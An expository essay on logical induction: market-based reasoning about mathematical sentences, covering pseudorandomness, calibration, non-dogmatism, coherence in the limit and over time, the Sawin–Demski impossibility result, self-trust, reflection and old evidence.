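Its premise uses weightings. A weighting gives each day n a number wₙ from 0 to 1, with an infinite total, and so picks out an infinite subsequence in which some members may count only in part. A weighting is generable from the market if an efficient program can write, for each n, a formula that computes wₙ from the prices through day n, using the same continuous operations as a trader's orders. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if its negation is. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

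(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

for every weighting generable from the market. If an efficient program lists the sentences, Peano arithmetic decides each of them, and the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, then Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

So the sequence has to look random even to efficient programs that can read the inductor's prices. This is a stronger requirement than looking random to efficient programs without that access, because the inductor takes more than polynomial time to run and its prices may reveal something that no efficient program could work out alone.

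For large n, a logical inductor on day n gives the usual example, "the nth digit of π is a 7", a probability near 0 or 1 rather than 10%. Known methods compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so an efficient program can list, for each n, whichever of "the nth digit is a 7" and "the nth digit is not a 7" is true. By provability induction, the price of the nth listed sentence on day n approaches a dollar as n grows.

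For the price to be 10 cents, the digits have to lie much further out. The formal example in "Logical Induction" uses digit number Ack(n, n) of π, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. On the usual definition, Ack(4, 4) is 3 less than a tower of seven 2s. If these digits are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the price of "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. Nobody has proved that they are pseudorandom, or even that sevens make up a tenth of all the digits of π. The 10-cent price is temporary, since the deductive process eventually decides each sentence and its price then goes to zero or a dollar.

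Suppose instead that the market kept pricing these sentences at 6 cents. A trader could buy whenever the price is below 8 cents, keeping at most one share's worth of undecided bets. Of every 1,000 shares bought at 6 cents, about 100 pay a dollar, so the trader spends $60 and collects about $100. The premise guarantees this payout rate even though the trader chose its purchases by looking at prices, because those purchases are themselves a weighting generable from the market. The definition has to cover weightings that depend on prices for this argument to work.

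Provability induction is the special case where the frequency p is 1. In a sequence of theorems, the frequency of truths is 1 under every weighting, so the sequence counts as pseudorandom, and the same trader profits from any lasting shortfall of the prices below 1.

### Calibration when the truth comes in clusters

A forecaster is well calibrated if claims given probability p turn out true about a fraction p of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a good reasoner fails this test. Sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in the kth cluster is equivalent to "the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even". A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence 50%. But each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so by the end of a cluster, at least 90% of the sentences so far have been true if that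 cluster is true, and at most 10% if it is false. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated at most points in the sequence, even though 50% was the right probability for every sentence.

The calibration theorem therefore guarantees less. It applies to any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, one per day, and any rational numbers a < b. A day counts if the price of its sentence lies between a and b, though only in part if the price is near a or b. Suppose the total weight of these days is infinite. If the weighted fraction of true sentences among them converges, its limit lies in [a, b]. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps coming back arbitrarily close to some number in that range.

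Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose only 60 of a forecaster's 100 claims at 80% are true. By adding 100 certain truths and labelling them 80% as well, the forecaster gets 160 out of 200 and a perfect record. A stronger theorem excludes such tricks by looking at every weighting generable from the market. The bias after n days is the weighted average of price minus truth,

(w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

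and for each weighting it returns arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If it converges, it converges to zero. The certain truths would not save the forecaster, because a weighting could pick them out and find every one of them underpriced by 20 cents.

A trader can profit from a lasting bias by working in batches. Suppose that, with equal weights, prices have exceeded the truth by at least 10 cents on average from some day on. After 100 sentences, the trader starts a batch of 1,900 and sells 1/1,900 of a share in each. Over all 2,000 sentences, prices exceed the truth by a total of at least $200, of which the first 100 sentences contribute at most $100. The batch therefore earns at least $100/1,900, or about 5 cents, and the trader never risks more than a dollar on it. Once the whole batch has settled, the trader begins another, again about nineteen times as long as everything before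 it. If the bias keeps changing sign, as it does with the clusters, some batches will lose money, so the theorem guarantees only that the bias returns to zero.

With good feedback, the bias does converge to zero, even if the frequency of true sentences does not converge. Feedback is good if the weighting uses only days spaced far enough apart that a computer can decide the sentence from one of them in a number of steps proportional to the number of the next. For example, if sentence n takes 2ⁿ steps to decide, the weighting may use days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, because deciding sentence 16 takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 steps. An efficient program can then check the market's guess on each of these days before the market makes the next one.

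The clusters need a broader notion of pseudorandomness. Garrabrant and colleagues use only weightings that put at most a fixed total weight on the days between n and f(n), for some function f that allows time for sentences to be decided. A billion equivalent sentences then count as only a few observations. If the parity of the digits is unpredictable to weightings of this kind, the day-n price of the nth cluster sentence approaches 50 cents as n grows.

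### Sentences that no proof will settle

Non-dogmatism means that the price of φ converges to a value below a dollar if Peano arithmetic does not prove φ, and to a value above zero if it does not refute φ.

For the second half, suppose the price of an irrefutable φ went to zero. A trader starts with a dollar and buys one share once the price is below 50 cents, another once it is below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since nothing refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth a dollar, so the trader exploits the market even if no share ever pays out. For the first half, a trader sells in the same pattern.

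This guarantee does not apply to the prices on any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price every sentence at zero on day 23, provided that its prices later recover.

When a theory has infinitely many axioms, a reasoner can give each axiom a positive probability and still give the whole theory probability zero. This would happen if it gave each axiom of set theory an independent 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable list of sentences that are jointly consistent with the background theory, there is some ε > 0 such that every sentence on the list has a limiting price of at least ε. Applying this result to the sentences "the first n axioms all hold" shows that a logical inductor gives the whole theory a positive probability, if it is consistent.

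The limiting price of an irrefutable sentence φ also has a lower bound that depends on how simple φ is. If the shortest program that prints φ is κ bits long, the limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where the constant C > 0 is the same for all sentences.

These results lie behind the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor, whose exact form needs a definition. A semimeasure gives each finite string x of bits a number M(x) from 0 to 1, with M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1), where x0 and x1 are x followed by one more bit. For a probability measure the two sides would be equal. The inequality leaves room for programs that print x and then stop. A semimeasure is universal if two conditions hold:

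- Some program can produce ever better lower estimates of each M(x), converging to it.
- For every other semimeasure ν that a program can approximate from below in this way, there is a constant c > 0 with M(x) ≥ c × ν(x) for every string x.

As the previous section reported, the limiting prices dominate M, with P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x) for some positive C, when the language has fresh symbols for the bits. This limits how many mistakes the prices can make on an infinite sequence printed by a program of k bits. M assigns every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least about 2^(−k), so the limiting prices assign it at least about C × 2^(−k). Each time these prices assign the actual next bit 50% or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half, which can happen at most about k + log₂(1/C) times. With k = 100 and C = 2⁻²⁰, the prices would make at most about 120 such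 mistakes over the whole sequence. No one knows the size of C, and the bound holds only for the limiting prices, which no computer can produce.

### Does the market outpace deduction in running time?

Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical inductors as outpacing deduction, which is true when time is counted in days. If the deductive process releases φₙ on day f(n), the market is already confident in φₙ on day n, f(n) − n days earlier, for all large n. But a day is only a stage of the computation, and the definition doesn't limit how long each stage takes.

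One deductive process lists, on day n, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The obvious way to compute this list is to check every string of up to n characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 100ⁿ such strings, so a market that runs the process this way has used at least 100ⁿ steps by day n, not counting the search for prices.

Suppose prg takes 2ⁿ steps on input n and no proof of the result is much shorter than a record of the run. For n = 30, the run takes about a billion steps, roughly a second on an ordinary computer, and the deductive process reaches the result around day one billion. A market that assigns the result high probability on day 30 is almost a billion days ahead, but it has used at least 10⁶⁰ steps. That is fewer than the deductive process would need, about 100 to the power of a billion, but far more than it takes to run prg and be certain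 of the result.

The table repeats the comparison for other programs, on the generous assumption that 100ⁿ steps is the market's whole cost.

| Steps to run prg on input n | Compared with the market's 100ⁿ | Is a good price on day n ahead of a direct run? |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | Fewer | No |
| 2ⁿ | Fewer | No |
| 2^(2ⁿ) | More, from n = 6 | Yes |

If the market's true running time were larger than 2^(2ⁿ), the last row would also change to "No", and only programs that run for longer than that would count. Let R(n) be the number of steps the market has used by the end of day n. In general, the claim is meaningful as a claim about running time only for sentences that take more than R(n) steps to settle by any known method.

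Such sentences exist for every computable inductor over Peano arithmetic. Let φₙ be "no proof in Peano arithmetic with at most 2^(2^R(n)) characters ends in a contradiction". Writing φₙ takes little time, because it contains a description of R rather than the value of R(n). If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each φₙ is a theorem, so the price of φₙ on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. Pavel Pudlák proved in the 1980s that the length of the shortest proof of such a statement grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the character limit in it. For large n, writing out a proof of φₙ would therefore take longer than all of the market's computation through day n.

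A reasoner could match this success simply by presuming every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point and answer it with another theorem. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the market's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. A reasoner that presumed consistency would be wrong about each theory on that list until someone found its contradiction.

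A further limit is the wait before prices become good, which grows as proofs get longer. A trader profits from a low price only after the deductive process settles the sentence, and until then the bet counts as a loss in some plausible world. If sentence n settles on day 2ⁿ, the process has settled only the first 19 sentences by day 1,000,000. The trader that holds one share at a time might bet on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then could not bet again until day 2^65,536. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders for ease of proof and that cleverer ones would work faster. Still, every trader has to wait for its first winnings before it can risk more than its initial budget. The market therefore has the fewest settled examples to learn from on the sequences where it ends up furthest ahead of proof.

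### Would a search for accurate programs do as well?

Ordinary machine learning may seem a simpler way to get these results. A developer could collect sentences already proved or refuted, search through efficient programs for a simple one that predicts them well, and use it on new sentences. If some betting strategy could beat that program, adjusting the program to resist the strategy would make it more accurate, and a powerful enough search would find the adjusted version. An idealised version of this proposal would replace the search with Solomonoff's predictor.

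I think this objection is largely right for questions with definite answers and plenty of examples. A search can find the pattern in prg at least as easily as a market can, and the theorems above give no reason to expect the market to find it sooner. Kosoy and Appel's framework pursues this idea directly, with the most accurate efficient program as its goal. But the proposal has several gaps as a replacement for the logical induction criterion.

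One possibility is that no single efficient program can pass the test. The previous section described a trader that runs such a program and bets on sentences about the program's own output. Adjusting the program to resist this trader produces another efficient program, which a slightly slower trader can run. The search would have to keep moving to slower programs forever, and its total running time would grow faster than any polynomial, as a logical inductor's does.

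Accuracy on average is also a weaker aim than inexploitability. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 100ⁿ strings of length n, and a list that adds one sentence a day makes up a vanishing share of all sentences. A program could misprice that list forever and still have an almost perfect average. But a trader could bet only on that list and profit from each mistake, so the criterion rules out such persistent mispricing on every efficiently computable list.

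Solomonoff's predictor M has a different weakness. Suppose we number the sentences, treat their truth values as a string of bits, and condition M on more axioms of Peano arithmetic each day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the probability M gives to the axioms taken together shrinks to zero, so the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved. If M gave positive probability to the set of complete and consistent truth assignments for arithmetic, we could use its lower estimates to generate such an assignment at random with some chance of success, which is impossible.

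The reply Garrabrant and colleagues stress most is that a trader only has to find a fault in the combined prices. A program that contained only the rule that the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to a dollar would do badly in a search for predictors, because it doesn't predict whether φ is true. As a trader, it corrects the two prices without determining which sentence is true. A developer could add a step to the search that repairs the winning predictor's output with rules of this kind, but the repairs would affect one another and would have to be made together, which is what the market does.

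Traders also correct the prices of sentences that are never settled. If Peano arithmetic proves neither φ nor "not φ", no later result will show that a predictor was wrong to give each of them 30%. A search that scores programs on settled sentences does not reward a program for giving them 30% and 70% instead. A trader that uses the dollar rule still corrects prices of 30% and 30%, because its profit does not depend on a proof of either sentence.

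## Coherence at one moment, in the limit and over time

Coherence, the requirement that beliefs fit together, can apply to three things. Coherence in the limit requires the probabilities that a reasoner approaches as its thinking time grows without bound to obey the laws of probability and every logical relation. Coherence at a finite time requires the probabilities it holds on a given day to respect a relation such as "these claims can't both be true" before it can settle either claim. Coherence over time requires today's probabilities to fit the ones the reasoner expects to hold later. A reasoner can be perfectly coherent in the limit and still do very badly on the other two.

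### Prices that settle

Haim Gaifman's *Concerning Measures in First Order Calculi* (1964) supplies exact conditions for the limit. Fix a consistent theory Γ, such as Peano arithmetic, and write P∞(φ) for the limiting probability of φ. Then P∞ is coherent if, for all sentences φ and ψ,

- P∞(φ) = 1 whenever Γ proves φ,
- P∞(φ) = 0 whenever Γ refutes φ,
- P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) whenever Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

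Gaifman showed that any such P∞ comes from a probability measure over models of the theory, which are structures in which all the axioms hold. P∞(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a model drawn at random from this measure. For Peano arithmetic, Yuan explains this as uncertainty about which model is the "true" system of whole numbers. Every theorem is true in all the models, but an undecidable sentence is true in some and false in others. For example, "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is false in some models with extra, infinitely large numbers, one of which counts within the model as encoding a proof of a contradiction.

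For a logical inductor, P∞(φ) is the limit of the daily price Pₙ(φ), so the price must converge. If it didn't, there would be a price p and a gap ε such that Pₙ(φ) was below p − ε infinitely often and above p + ε infinitely often. With p at 50 cents and ε at 10 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy below 40 cents and sell above 60, making at least 20 cents per share each time.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this trader needs some care, even apart from the continuity rule. It might buy 10 shares while the price is low and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Every batch makes money, but the amount at risk keeps growing, so the trader's possible losses have no bound and it does not exploit the market. Their trader therefore never holds more than one share. If it already holds a fraction H of a share, its order for the day is

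(1 − H) × L − H × U,

where L rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls from p − ε/2 to p − ε, and U rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from p + ε/2 to p + ε. In the example it starts buying below 45 cents and has a full share by 40, then starts selling above 55 and has sold everything by 60.

Everything it buys costs at least 5 cents a share less than 50 cents, and everything it sells brings in at least 5 cents more. Its cash is therefore never less than

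−50 cents + 5 cents × (total number of shares bought and sold).

The trader's holdings are worth at least zero in every world, so it never risks more than 50 cents. After 100 full swings it has traded 200 shares and has at least $9.50. If the swings never ended, its gains would be unlimited while its risk stayed bounded. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so the price must converge. The gains don't depend on learning whether φ is true, so the prices of undecidable sentences converge too.

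A trader can also exploit the market if the limiting prices violate any of Gaifman's conditions. If Γ proves φ but the limiting price of φ is below a dollar, a trader can buy a share every day once the deductive process has released φ and the price has nearly settled, as in the earlier example of "1+1=2". If Γ refutes φ but the limiting price is above zero, the trader can sell shares instead.

Suppose φ and ψ are mutually exclusive and their prices converge to 30 and 40 cents, but the price of "φ or ψ" converges to 60 cents instead of the 70 required by the addition rule. Once the deductive process has ruled out φ and ψ both being true and the prices have nearly settled, a trader can buy one share of "φ or ψ" and sell one share each of φ and ψ every day. Each day it takes in about 70 cents and pays about 60. Its holdings cancel in every plausible world, because if φ or ψ is true, the dollar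 it receives for "φ or ψ" covers the dollar it owes. If the price of "φ or ψ" were too high, the trader would make the opposite trades. The criterion rules out exploitation by any efficient trader, so it is enough that a trader with the right limits and starting day in its program exists, even if nobody knows those numbers.

### Coherent in the limit, foolish until then

The previous section's reasoner, which gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, is right about every theorem in the limit. It isn't quite coherent, because an undecidable sentence and its negation both stay at 0 while their disjunction goes to 1. An easy fix is to number all the sentences and, on day n, go through the first n in order, labelling each one true unless n steps of proof search find a contradiction between it, the axioms and the sentences already labelled true. Once the earlier labels have settled,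 a sentence can change from true to false at most once. The final labels form a complete and consistent theory, so giving true sentences probability 1 and false ones probability 0 satisfies all of Gaifman's conditions.

This repaired reasoner gives bad estimates for the digits of π. If "the 10^100th digit is 0" comes before the nine alternatives in the list, the reasoner is certain of it until the search finds a refutation. It is also permanently certain about every undecidable sentence, solely because of the order of the list.

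Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) in effect makes the order random. A process draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ is in the resulting theory. A consistent sentence with a one in a million chance of being drawn first therefore gets a probability of at least one in a million, which removes the arbitrary certainty. No program can decide whether a set of sentences is consistent, but a program can approximate the process by removing a sentence when it finds a contradiction.

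Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Demski's algorithm was already computable and coherent in the limit. They claim that their own prices become reasonable before the proofs are found. In Demski's approximation, a contradiction has no effect until the search reaches it, so relations with long proofs don't affect the probabilities until then.

### Relations that hold before anyone runs the program

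Coherence at a finite time is harder even to state. Before anyone runs a program, the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims about its output should sum to at most 1. But a reasoner whose current probabilities respected every logical relation would have to be logically omniscient. Even if the probabilities only had to respect relations built from "and", "or" and "not", every tautology would need probability 1, and nobody knows an efficient way to recognise all tautologies. So any workable proposal has to limit which relations the probabilities must respect, or give the reasoner time to learn them.

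One approach requires probabilities to respect only the logical relations that the reasoner has already recognised. Hacking's weakened axioms take this approach. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) does too, relaxing the rule that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B by applying it only once someone has proved the implication. The program prg from the previous section always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this in general. A reasoner that had not yet proved this for input 1,000,000 could give each of the three outputs a probability of 10%, for a total of 30%. It could do the same for every later input, however many earlier outputs had been 0, 1 or 2.

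*Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Nate Soares, asks instead that the reasoner pick up such patterns. It sets three conditions on the sequence of probabilities, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as "0 = 1":

1. Pₙ(⊥) → 0.
2. Pₙ(φₙ) converges for every efficiently computable sequence in which each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁.
3. Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) → 1 for every efficiently computable sequence of triples in which, provably, exactly one sentence is true.

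The second condition makes the probability of every fixed sentence converge, because a sentence implies itself. If every φₙ is a theorem, then exactly one of φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so Pₙ(φₙ) → 1, which is provability induction. Gaifman's addition rule comes from comparing two triples. If φ and ψ exclude each other, exactly one of φ, ψ and "neither" is true, and exactly one of "φ or ψ", "neither" and ⊥ is true. Both triples sum to 1 in the limit, so P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

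Logical inductors satisfy all of these conditions and stronger ones. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of k sentences, and Γ proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true. Then the sum of the nth group's prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the sum kept returning to $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each sentence in the group, wait until every plausible world made exactly one of them true, pay out $1 and keep 5 cents.

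The general theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call affine coherence, covers linear inequalities between truth values, provided an efficient program can write them down and their coefficients stay within a fixed bound. In one of their examples, exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The seven prices eventually sum to about $3, even while it is still unclear which sentences are true. If a proof then refutes one of the sentences, its price falls and the other six have to rise to keep the sum near $3. The theorem also covers implications. If prg returns 0 whenever another program gives an error message, then for large n, the price of "prg(n) = 0" on day n will be at least about as high as the price of the sentence saying that the other program gives the error message.

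In the comments under Yuan's post, Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on a historical case of this kind. Morgan recalls that experts had no consensus about the Poincaré conjecture before William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces. Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implied it, and the experts came to believe both because of evidence for the broader conjecture that was independent of Poincaré's. Morgan called this paradoxical, but Corfield finds it natural if beliefs about mathematics are treated as probabilities. When A implies B, Pr(B) can't be below Pr(A), so if new evidence raises Pr(A) from 20% to 80%, Pr(B) must be at least 80%, even if nobody has studied B directly.

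Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", added in the same discussion that the market learns looser relations too. If corresponding sentences in two efficiently listed sequences nearly always have the same truth value, their prices come together, except where a difference between the prices makes them more accurate. He described this as a sense in which the market detects analogies. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use would take the form of two matching lists of sentences, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

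All these guarantees concern the nth group on day n as n grows. The criterion still allows the prices of rival claims about a particular program to sum to more than a dollar on a particular day. The market meets the requirement of coherence at a finite time only on most days of an infinite sequence, with no bound on when those days begin.

### Why a computable reasoner must miss some universal truths

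Gaifman's 1964 paper is also the origin of a requirement about generalisation known as Gaifman inductivity. It applies to universal claims whose instances a program can check one at a time, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. As the reasoner confirms more of the instances, and in the limit all of them, its probability for the claim should approach 1. A reasoner that met this requirement could learn a general truth from its cases even if no proof existed.

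Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no reasoner can combine this with three other conditions that look just as reasonable:

- Computability: a program prints P₁, P₂, …, and these converge to P∞.
- Non-dogmatism: P∞(φ) is 0 only if the theory refutes φ.
- A weak form of coherence. It is enough that if P∞(A) = 1 and A provably implies B, then P∞(B) = 1 and P∞(not B) = 0.

Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a self-referential sentence δ that shows the conflict. δ is provably equivalent to "for every k and every N, there is a day n after N with Pₙ(not δ) > 1 − 1/k". So δ is true exactly when the probability of "not δ" gets arbitrarily close to 1 on arbitrarily late days.

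1. Suppose that δ is false. Then for some k and N, Pₙ(not δ) is at most 1 − 1/k on every day after N. This is a universal claim, and a program can check each day, so by Gaifman inductivity its limiting probability is 1.
2. The universal claim implies "not δ", so weak coherence gives P∞(not δ) = 1. But then Pₙ(not δ) does come arbitrarily close to 1, which contradicts step 1.
3. So δ is true, and the probability of "not δ" keeps coming back close to 1. Since it converges, it converges to 1, and the probability of δ converges to 0.

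The reasoner ends up certain that δ, a true sentence, is false. If the theory proves only truths, it doesn't refute δ, so the reasoner has violated non-dogmatism. The argument needs computability because δ has to describe Pₙ in arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues add that under full coherence, computability and Gaifman inductivity conflict even without requiring non-dogmatism.

A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic avoids the problem by never becoming certain. If its price for "not δ" approached a dollar, δ would be true, and the inductor would have become certain of a falsehood that has no proof. Non-dogmatism rules this out. So δ is false, and from some day on the price stays below a fixed value less than a dollar. This is a true universal claim about all the days from then on. The inductor can check the claim for each day, but its price for the whole claim never converges to a dollar.

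| Proposal | Computable in the limit | Coherent in the limit | Non-dogmatic | Gaifman inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0 until proved | Yes | No | No | No |
| Labels in a fixed order | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Demski (2012) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hutter and others (2013) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inductive coherence (2016) | Yes | Yes | Not required | No |
| Logical inductors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

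Marcus Hutter and three co-authors made the opposite choice in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2013). Their distribution meets every requirement except computability, and no program can even approximate it.

Because a logical inductor is not Gaifman inductive, the probability it gives to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1 forever. For any computable f, the inductor does become confident that no proof of up to f(n) characters ends in a contradiction, but it remains uncertain about all proofs at once. Someone who takes arithmetic to be about the ordinary whole numbers will count this as a failure to learn, because the inductor never rules out models with infinitely large numbers. But certainty would also have a drawback. The axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is compatible with Peano arithmetic, and a reasoner that had given it probability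 0 could not sensibly consider what follows from it.

### Learning by thinking

On the usual Bayesian account, someone who learns E changes their probability for A to Pr(A | E). Yuan's example is a coherent reasoner that accepts Peano arithmetic and then comes to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Conditioning removes the models in which Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. A coherent reasoner cannot learn a digit of π this way, because it already assigns probability 0 or 1 to every claim about the digit.

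A logical inductor can learn in both ways. Its conditional price for φ given ψ is Pₙ(φ and ψ)/Pₙ(ψ), capped at 1. The cap matters early on, when the market may still price "φ and ψ" above ψ. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped conditional probability is 1,200%. Despite such early errors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sequence of conditional prices is a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. A user could start from an empty theory, condition on the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic on day n, and obtain a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

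Thinking changes prices in another way. Between day n and day n + 1, traders win or lose money and new traders join, and no formula comparable to Bayes' theorem gives tomorrow's price from today's. Hacking noticed a related gap in 1967. Dutch book arguments show that betting odds should be coherent at a single moment, but not that a person who learns E must then adopt the old Pr(A given E) as the new probability of A. He called that step the dynamic assumption of Bayesianism. Without this assumption, something else has to distinguish sensible changes of mind from arbitrary ones. For logical inductors, the relevant theorems concern the market's prices for claims about its own prices.

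### What a market expects of its own prices

A logical inductor is a program, so arithmetic can describe it, and "the price of φ on day n is between 60 and 80 cents" is an arithmetical sentence with its own price. By the introspection theorem, the prices of such sentences become accurate. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences φₙ, each with a price range and a margin δₙ, and the margins shrink to zero. On day n, the inductor also prices the sentence "the price of φₙ is in its range". This second price approaches a dollar when the price of φₙ is inside the range by more than δₙ, and zero when it is outside by more than δₙ. No guarantee is possible when the price of φₙ is within δₙ of an endpoint, because the prices of sentences that refer to their own prices end up there.

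Efficient traders can enforce this even though the market is so slow to compute. A trader's orders can depend directly on today's price, so the trader doesn't have to run the market to learn it. If φₙ costs 70 cents and "φₙ costs between 60 and 80 cents" is cheap, the trader buys the second sentence and waits for the deductive process to confirm it.

To go from today's price to tomorrow's, the market needs expected values. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expectation on day n as

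Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × (Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)).

On day 4, if "X > 0", "X > ¼", "X > ½" and "X > ¾" cost 100, 80, 50 and 10 cents, the expectation is 0.6. The more familiar method, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results, could give an expectation above 1 if the market's prices don't yet reflect that X has only one value.

The theorem called "no expected net update" is then

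Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n)) → 0,

where f(n) is any later day that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n), such as 2n or 2ⁿ. A trade shows why it holds. If φₙ costs 40 cents today while the market expects it to cost 60 cents on day f(n), a trader buys a share of φₙ and sells, for 60 cents, a bundle of shares that pays out whatever φₙ turns out to cost on that day. When the day comes it sells φₙ at the going price, which covers what it owes on the bundle apart from a small rounding error. It keeps about 20 cents whatever the later price is. The condition on f ensures that an efficient trader can recognise the day when it arrives.

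An ordinary Bayesian has the same property. If a detective thinks tomorrow's evidence is equally likely to raise the probability of Miss Scarlet's guilt to 90% or lower it to 10%, the probability today must be 50%. But a reasoner can have this property and still completely distrust its future self. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that gives φ 50% today and is sure that its later self will calculate the answer and then give φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is still 50%, so there is no expected net update.

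The self-trust theorem rules this out. It needs a softened test of whether the later price is above p. Let Sₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δₙ, and let it rise in a straight line in between. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Sₙ) ≥ p × Eₙ(Sₙ),

up to an error that vanishes as n grows. When Eₙ(Sₙ) stays well above zero, dividing by it gives the informal reading: supposing that the later price will be above p, φₙ is now at least p likely. For the insane reasoner with p at 90%, the later probability exceeds p half the time, but only when φ is false. The left side is 0 and the right side is 0.45, so it fails.

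The test has to be soft because a sentence can refer to its own later price. Suppose φₙ is the claim that its own price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents. If the later price is exactly 50 cents, φₙ is false, and a reasoner told this should give φₙ almost no probability. A reasoner told only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents can't tell which side it will fall on, so it should give φₙ about 50%. Logical inductors do both. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with proof-based systems, where the analogous self-trust is "if I prove φ, then φ is true". Applied to a contradiction, that principle implies that the system is consistent, which no sufficiently strong consistent system can prove about itself.

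Philosophers know the Bayesian version of self-trust as the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* (1984):

Pr_now(A, given that Pr_later(A) = r) = r.

The self-trust theorem closely resembles van Fraassen's equation, and applying it to "not φ" gives a matching upper bound. But the equation can fail for sentences about later prices. If A is "my later probability for A will be below 50%" and r is 50%, the left side should be 0, because A is false when the later probability is exactly 50%, while the right side is 50%. So logical inductors obey reflection only when their information about the later price is slightly blurred.

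The best-known objections to reflection involve later selves that don't deserve trust. In 1991, David Christensen described a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it shouldn't conclude today that they will probably be able to fly. The self-trust theorem doesn't contradict this, because it covers only later selves that belong to the same unexploitable market. A logical inductor may price every sentence at zero on day 23, and nothing guarantees that it trusts those prices on day 22. But such days can't recur forever in an efficiently recognisable pattern, because traders would profit from it. Van Fraassen proposed reflection as a requirement of rationality, whereas a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs as a consequence of their being good, which they aren't in Christensen's example.

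### Old evidence

Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). In a 1983 paper, Daniel Garber answered it by adding the sentence L, "the theory T implies the evidence E", to the language as an unanalysed unit. For the discovery of L to raise confidence in T, he needed Pr(L) to be strictly between 0 and 1 and Pr(T given L) to be greater than Pr(T).

A logical inductor fills one gap in this answer. Provability can be expressed in arithmetic, so L is an ordinary sentence of the language. Its price can lie between zero and a dollar before anyone finds the derivation, and traders connect that price with the prices of other claims about T, its rivals and its consequences. L's price also eventually reflects all the logical properties of a claim about provability, which Garber's rule did not ensure. However, none of the theorems guarantees that learning L raises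 the price of T or specifies the size of any increase.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave it unclear whether logical inductors make good use of old evidence. In their algorithm, TradingFirm brings in trader k only on day k, with a fixed weight, so a trader that captures Einstein's theory would get no credit for the profit it could have made on Mercury's orbit before it joined. Solomonoff's predictor, in contrast, scores every hypothesis on all the data from the start. But a trader can test each new theory against old data and bet only on theories that pass. Such a trader can earn money from later predictions, and its bets then make the prices reflect the old data.

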